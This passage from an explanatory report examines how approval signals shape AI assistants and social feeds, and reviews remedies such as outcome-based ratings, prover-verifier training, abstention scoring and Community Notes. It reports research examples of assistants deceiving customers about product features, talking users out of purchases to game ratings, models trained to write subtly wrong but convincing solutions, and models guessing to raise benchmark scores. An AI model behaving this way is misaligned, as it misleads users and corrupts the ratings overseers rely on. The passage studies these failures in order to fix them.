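Wan and colleagues see this as a failure to judge credibility the way people do, but people aren't a good standard here. Voters in Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones. A language model added the references to Wan and colleagues' paragraphs, so some may have been invented, and it would have been right to ignore those. The models were still easy to influence in a different way.

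When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a single paragraph was, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs swayed the models' answers. A company that wanted to know what sways its assistant would have to test its behaviour, as the researchers did, rather than rely on the assistant's own account.

The experiment measured persuasiveness, not accuracy, because the researchers chose questions on which sources disagree and didn't determine which were right. It also used models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so some of the weaknesses may have disappeared since. Even those models differed from one another. Paragraphs closer in meaning to the question won more often with every model except GPT-4.

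Website owners could use such findings to get a product mentioned more often. Wan and colleagues cite work by Pranjal Aggarwal and others on "generative engine optimization", which rewrites pages so that more of their text appears in a model's answers. The goal is visibility, and the rewriting might help either an accurate page that answers the question clearly or a false one.

Arena's factuality audit measured accuracy more directly, but it judged finished answers, so it can't show where a false claim came from. The source could be a page that someone wrote to attract models, an honest mistake on a website, or the assistant itself. The audit also can't show whether competition between website owners is making the answers better or worse.

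### How far the comparison carries to chatbots

A feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, whereas preference training changes what an assistant says. This difference shrinks over time, because creators and website owners learn from the ranking and change what they produce, just as training changes a model's answers. In this comparison, the preference model corresponds to the ranking formula, and flattery or confident padding to clickbait.

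Google can demote a spam page, but it can't make the owner write a better one. An AI company controls both how answers are scored and the model that writes them. If it finds its assistant too flattering, it can change the reward and retrain the model, or bring back an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The same control makes mistakes more uniform. Thousands of website owners usually make different errors unless they copy one another, while a badly chosen reward affects every user of the assistant at once.

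People also have different reasons for approving of a post than of a chatbot's answer. A retweet publicly shows followers what someone stands for, which is part of why outrage spreads. Most people talk to a chatbot alone, with nobody to impress, so Vosoughi and colleagues' 70% figure is a poor guide to how often users would prefer a false answer. The falsehoods may also appeal for different reasons. False claims on Twitter stood out because they were new to the people who shared them, whereas a sycophantic assistant repeats what the user already thinks. A claim can be new and still fit the reader's views, such as a shocking story about a politician they already dislike.

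Milli and colleagues' findings probably apply better to AI assistants, because AI companies face a similar choice between measuring engagement and asking users what they want. People may keep talking to an assistant they would not choose on reflection, so asking them could remove some of the behaviour that merely holds their attention. But users who wanted fewer tweets from their opponents might also ask for an assistant that contradicts them less.

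Assistants that search the web are subject to both kinds of selection. Website owners compete to be found and quoted, and the company trains the assistant to write answers that users like. Even a company that rewarded only accuracy in training would still have to deal with the competition among websites, since its assistant could find the same error on five pages that had copied it from one another.

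## Experiments that changed what earns approval

Milli and colleagues changed what counted as approval by ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, but they didn't measure whether the tweets were true. Other researchers have changed when people give approval, how easily they can check an answer, or the penalty for a wrong answer, and then measured accuracy. Several of these changes improved it, though mostly in simulations or on questions with known answers.

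### Ratings given after the outcome

People who rate advice at the end of a conversation have to predict how the advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people rate the advice after the outcome instead.

In their main simulation, a shopping assistant knows the features of three products and the customer has to ask about them. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The outcome scores 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy an unsuitable product. If they buy a suitable one, the score is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scores 0.8.

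Liang and colleagues trained one version of the assistant on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater learned how the purchase had turned out. Another language model played both the customer and the rater. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the average value of the decisions fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With later ratings, satisfaction and value both rose, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions was suitable.

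The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two finished assistants:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

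Customers voting at the end of the conversation would have rated the two assistants about equally, with the better one only slightly lower. Yet the other assistant led most of its customers to a decision they regretted. People tested only the finished assistants, however, so the experiment doesn't show that ratings from real customers would train a model equally well.

Waiting for real outcomes would slow training. A customer can discover a television's resolution within a day, but the results of career advice may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome. The simulation may be wrong, but it can run without using what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort the result. It also reveals the outcome even when the advice was unsurprising, whereas the users in Cheng and Reshidi's model mostly checked answers that surprised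 them.

An assistant might still game later ratings by discouraging purchases. In the test with people, customers who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't find out that they had missed a suitable product. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly learned to talk users out of trips it couldn't book. Later ratings also don't reflect any harm that appears after users give them.

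A shop that has to take back unwanted televisions has a clear reason to adopt this method. A company that sells subscriptions to a general assistant has less reason, because users may never connect a bad decision with the advice that led to it. It could still benefit if the training carried over to other subjects, and there is some evidence that it does. Training with this method only on shopping raised the model's average score on a set of tests for false statements from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly, to 0.43. Sycophancy barely changed with either method.

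### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Where an answer can be checked immediately, a company can instead train its model to make checking easier. Rewarding only correctness doesn't achieve this. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

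Kirchner and colleagues' alternative uses two models. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether they are correct. Instructions tell the prover to be either "helpful" and write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky" and write wrong solutions that convince it. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using an answer key and examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
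2. The prover practises both roles against the new verifier. A helpful solution that is more convincing than average earns its margin above the average if it is correct and loses the same amount if it is wrong. For sneaky solutions, the signs are reversed. Any solution that is less convincing than average gets −1.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, the contractors judged the prover's solutions about as well as they judged those of the starting model, which was much less accurate. The verifier also became harder to fool. When the researchers trained new provers specifically to deceive it, a verifier about a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack after the first round. One about a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

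The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest a company might avoid much of it by having one model solve the problem and another write the explanation.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as in ordinary preference training. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then trained the verifier on the deceptive ones. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, but contractors didn't get significantly better at judging the prover's solutions. That comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is weak evidence that the reward for correctness is necessary for readable solutions.

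The method also trains the model to deceive skillfully, because the same model acts as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones often contained a single subtle mistake, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem, and contractors caught fewer of them (again in a flawed pilot study). A company that released the model would have to prevent users from switching it into the sneaky role.

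The sneaky solutions could, however, help train critic models, which point out possible errors to a rater. Unlike the prover-verifier method, a critic helps the person or model judging an answer without changing the answer. Critics helped the judges in some of Elasky and colleagues' debates but not in others. Kenton and colleagues' critic also criticized correct solutions, so raters who rely on a critic may reject good answers instead of accepting bad ones. If a company used critics only during training, users wouldn't see these disputes, but the company would have to pay for an extra model and for the time raters spend reading its objections.

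Companies have the most reason to accept the legibility tax when customers must check the work before using it, as when an engineer reviews code. A customer who only wants a correct final answer would prefer the more accurate model, which would also score higher on a benchmark that grades only final answers. Kirchner and colleagues' method requires problems with known answers, and they tested it on one set of fairly easy problems. They hoped that training on many subjects would make explanations clearer in subjects without an answer key, but they didn't test this.

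### Credit for admitting doubt

Tests with answer keys also influence whether models guess or answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models invent facts partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, which scores answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10, might give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

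Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much a wrong answer costs. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A model that has probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If it is only 60% sure, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

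The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

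The *Nature* paper also tests a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. This is how the safeguard changed the models' average scores when the questions didn't mention any penalty:

| Model | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
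| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A company that wanted the highest accuracy score would leave the safeguard out, even though it improves every model's score on the second measure. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty tested. With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The safeguard also roughly triples the number of requests to the model, which makes answers slower or more expensive.

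Telling a model the penalty for errors is not enough to make it abstain when it should. The four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard they all scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Smaller models may respond to an invitation to abstain but not to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more.

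Abstaining this often makes a model less useful. At a threshold of 0.5, the models with the extra line answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Moon also had software estimate the chance that each answer was correct and show only answers whose estimate was above the threshold. That system answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, and scored 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 for the models with the extra line. However, the software needed questions with known answers to calibrate its estimates. When Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another, the system sometimes did worse than a model that never answered.

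Training can teach abstention more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If the reward is too high, though, a model can learn to refuse everything, as happened in research that Moon cites. A change in the prompt can also undo the learned caution. Moon trained one model to abstain below a stated threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered about 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share to more than 93%.

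If only one company's model abstains when unsure, that company may lose both benchmark points and users. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, texts that expressed doubt won less often than plain statements. If the main benchmarks all penalized errors, caution would no longer lower a company's ranking, but users could still prefer a more confident competitor. Arena's optional accuracy weighting only partly changes this, since it treats an answer with no checkable claims as tied with an accurate one.

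Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* paper that users also rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. A model could therefore learn to be cautious on tests with a stated penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Customers who could be harmed by a mistake, such as a law firm that might file an invented citation, have a stronger reason to choose the cautious model than people asking out of curiosity.

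### Approval from people who usually disagree

All of these methods need a known answer or an outcome, at least during training. On political questions, people often dispute even the facts, and a simple vote favours whichever side has more voters. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, handles this by showing everyone only the notes that raters who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Users write these short notes to correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate them.

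The system fits this formula to ratings of 0 (not helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) and 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the general average and i<sub>u</sub> is how generous rater u is. The factors f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, which the system infers from who agrees with whom. Their product is positive when the note suits the rater's side. The remaining term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the note's helpfulness after the formula accounts for partisanship. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note needs an i<sub>n</sub> of at least 0.40 and an f<sub>n</sub> between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks.

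Suppose that μ + i<sub>u</sub> is 0.3 for everyone, and that raters on the two sides have an f<sub>u</sub> of 0.5 and −0.5. These values are illustrative:

| Note | i<sub>n</sub> | f<sub>n</sub> | Rating from one side | Rating from the other | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Yes, if it passes the other checks |
| Partisan | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |

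If 90% of the partisan note's raters come from the side that likes it, its average rating is 0.82. The balanced note averages 0.80 with equal numbers of raters from each side. A simple average would therefore rank the partisan note higher.

Some evidence suggests that the notes X shows are accurate. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) cites research that found more than 97% of notes about vaccines were accurate and that people had viewed them more than 200 million times. The research covers one topic, on which experts largely agree. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how much the ranking contributed, because volunteers might write mostly accurate notes without it.

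The main drawback is that X shows few notes. The formula pulls i<sub>n</sub> towards zero unless many ratings support a higher value, which protects against chance results and small groups that vote together but also holds back good notes. In an analysis of 529,847 notes, *Needs More Ratings* finds that about a third had good enough ratings to qualify but not enough of them. The paper proposes a rule that would publish more notes sooner by comparing them with notes X has already published. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the share of notes that the system rates helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and people whose notes never appear may stop writing them.

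A correction does little good after most people have seen the post, so AI might help by writing notes faster. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares notes written by people, by AI and by both together on the system's own helpfulness score and the time each note took to get a verdict. That score still measures approval, so an AI trained to maximise it might learn to write notes that sound acceptable to both sides rather than notes that are correct.

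Agreement between opposing sides doesn't guarantee truth. Democrats and Republicans may be equally likely to think, wrongly, that the sun is yellow in space, so a note saying so could pass. The method also can't correct errors that nobody writes a note about, as *Community Notes* (2025) points out. A group could try to manipulate the system with accounts that first build a record of voting with the other side. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) uses 212.9 million ratings to examine whether a single scale of opinion misses a second kind of disagreement. If so, a note could win agreement across one divide and still be partisan on the other.

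Both X and Meta use this kind of ranking for notes, so companies that compete for attention will evidently adopt it. It has little effect on their business, because they can still rank the posts themselves by engagement. An AI company could apply the same method to preference training by having raters with different views score the same answers. This should reduce political slant, but not a bias toward confident or flattering answers, which raters on both sides may like. The method also doesn't work for votes in private conversations, where only one person sees each answer. Some users who like an assistant that takes their side might also leave for a more partisan competitor.

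### Buttons for trust and distrust

A simpler change is to ask people whether they trust a post rather than whether they like it. A "like" can mean that the post is funny, well written or good for one's side, whereas "trust" refers more directly to whether it is true. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (*Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, 2023) ran six experiments with 951 participants to test whether this difference affects what people share.

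In the first experiment, 106 people reacted to 50 true and 50 false news posts using any of four buttons. They pressed "trust" 9.9 percentage points more often on true posts than on false ones, and "distrust" 15.6 points more often on false posts than on true ones. The differences were smaller for "like" (6.0 points) and "dislike" (3.4 points). The "trust" and "distrust" buttons let people express more of what they already knew about the posts.

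New participants then chose which posts to share and saw how many reactions each shared post got. They believed that the reactions came from other users in real time, but the researchers took them from the first experiment. This table shows how much more often people shared true posts than false ones, in percentage points:

| Feedback on shared posts | One kind of reaction shown (288 people) | Positive and negative reactions shown (391 people) |
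|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Likes or dislikes | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust or distrust | 18.0 | 10.1 |

The second group saw only posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted about equally in the first experiment, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. In both groups, trust and distrust feedback made people more selective than likes and dislikes did. In the second group, people who saw both trust and distrust shared 36% of the posts, compared with 30% for likes and dislikes and 26% without feedback, so the gain did not come from sharing less. The effect on beliefs was less consistent. People who received trust or distrust feedback judged the accuracy of posts slightly better in three of four experiments.

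The participants had no reason to manipulate their feedback. On a real network, partisans could press "distrust" on true stories they disliked, and authors could learn to make false stories look trustworthy. The sessions were also short and took place on a simulated platform, so it is unclear whether the gain would last once users and authors had adapted.

A social network would have some reason to try the buttons. In the first experiment, people used them more often than "like" and "dislike", and in the later ones they shared at least as much when they received trust feedback as when they received likes. But a network might lose activity if people who write popular false stories left after attracting too much distrust, which the experiments couldn't test.

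An AI company could add the same buttons to its assistant at little cost, but they would probably improve accuracy less than they did in Globig and colleagues' experiments. Participants in those experiments could often recognise a false headline, whereas people usually ask an assistant about things they don't know. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted the affirming assistant more than the critical one, and Hosking and colleagues' raters noticed the fewest errors in answers that sounded authoritative. An assistant trained to earn more trust might therefore learn to agree with users and sound confident.
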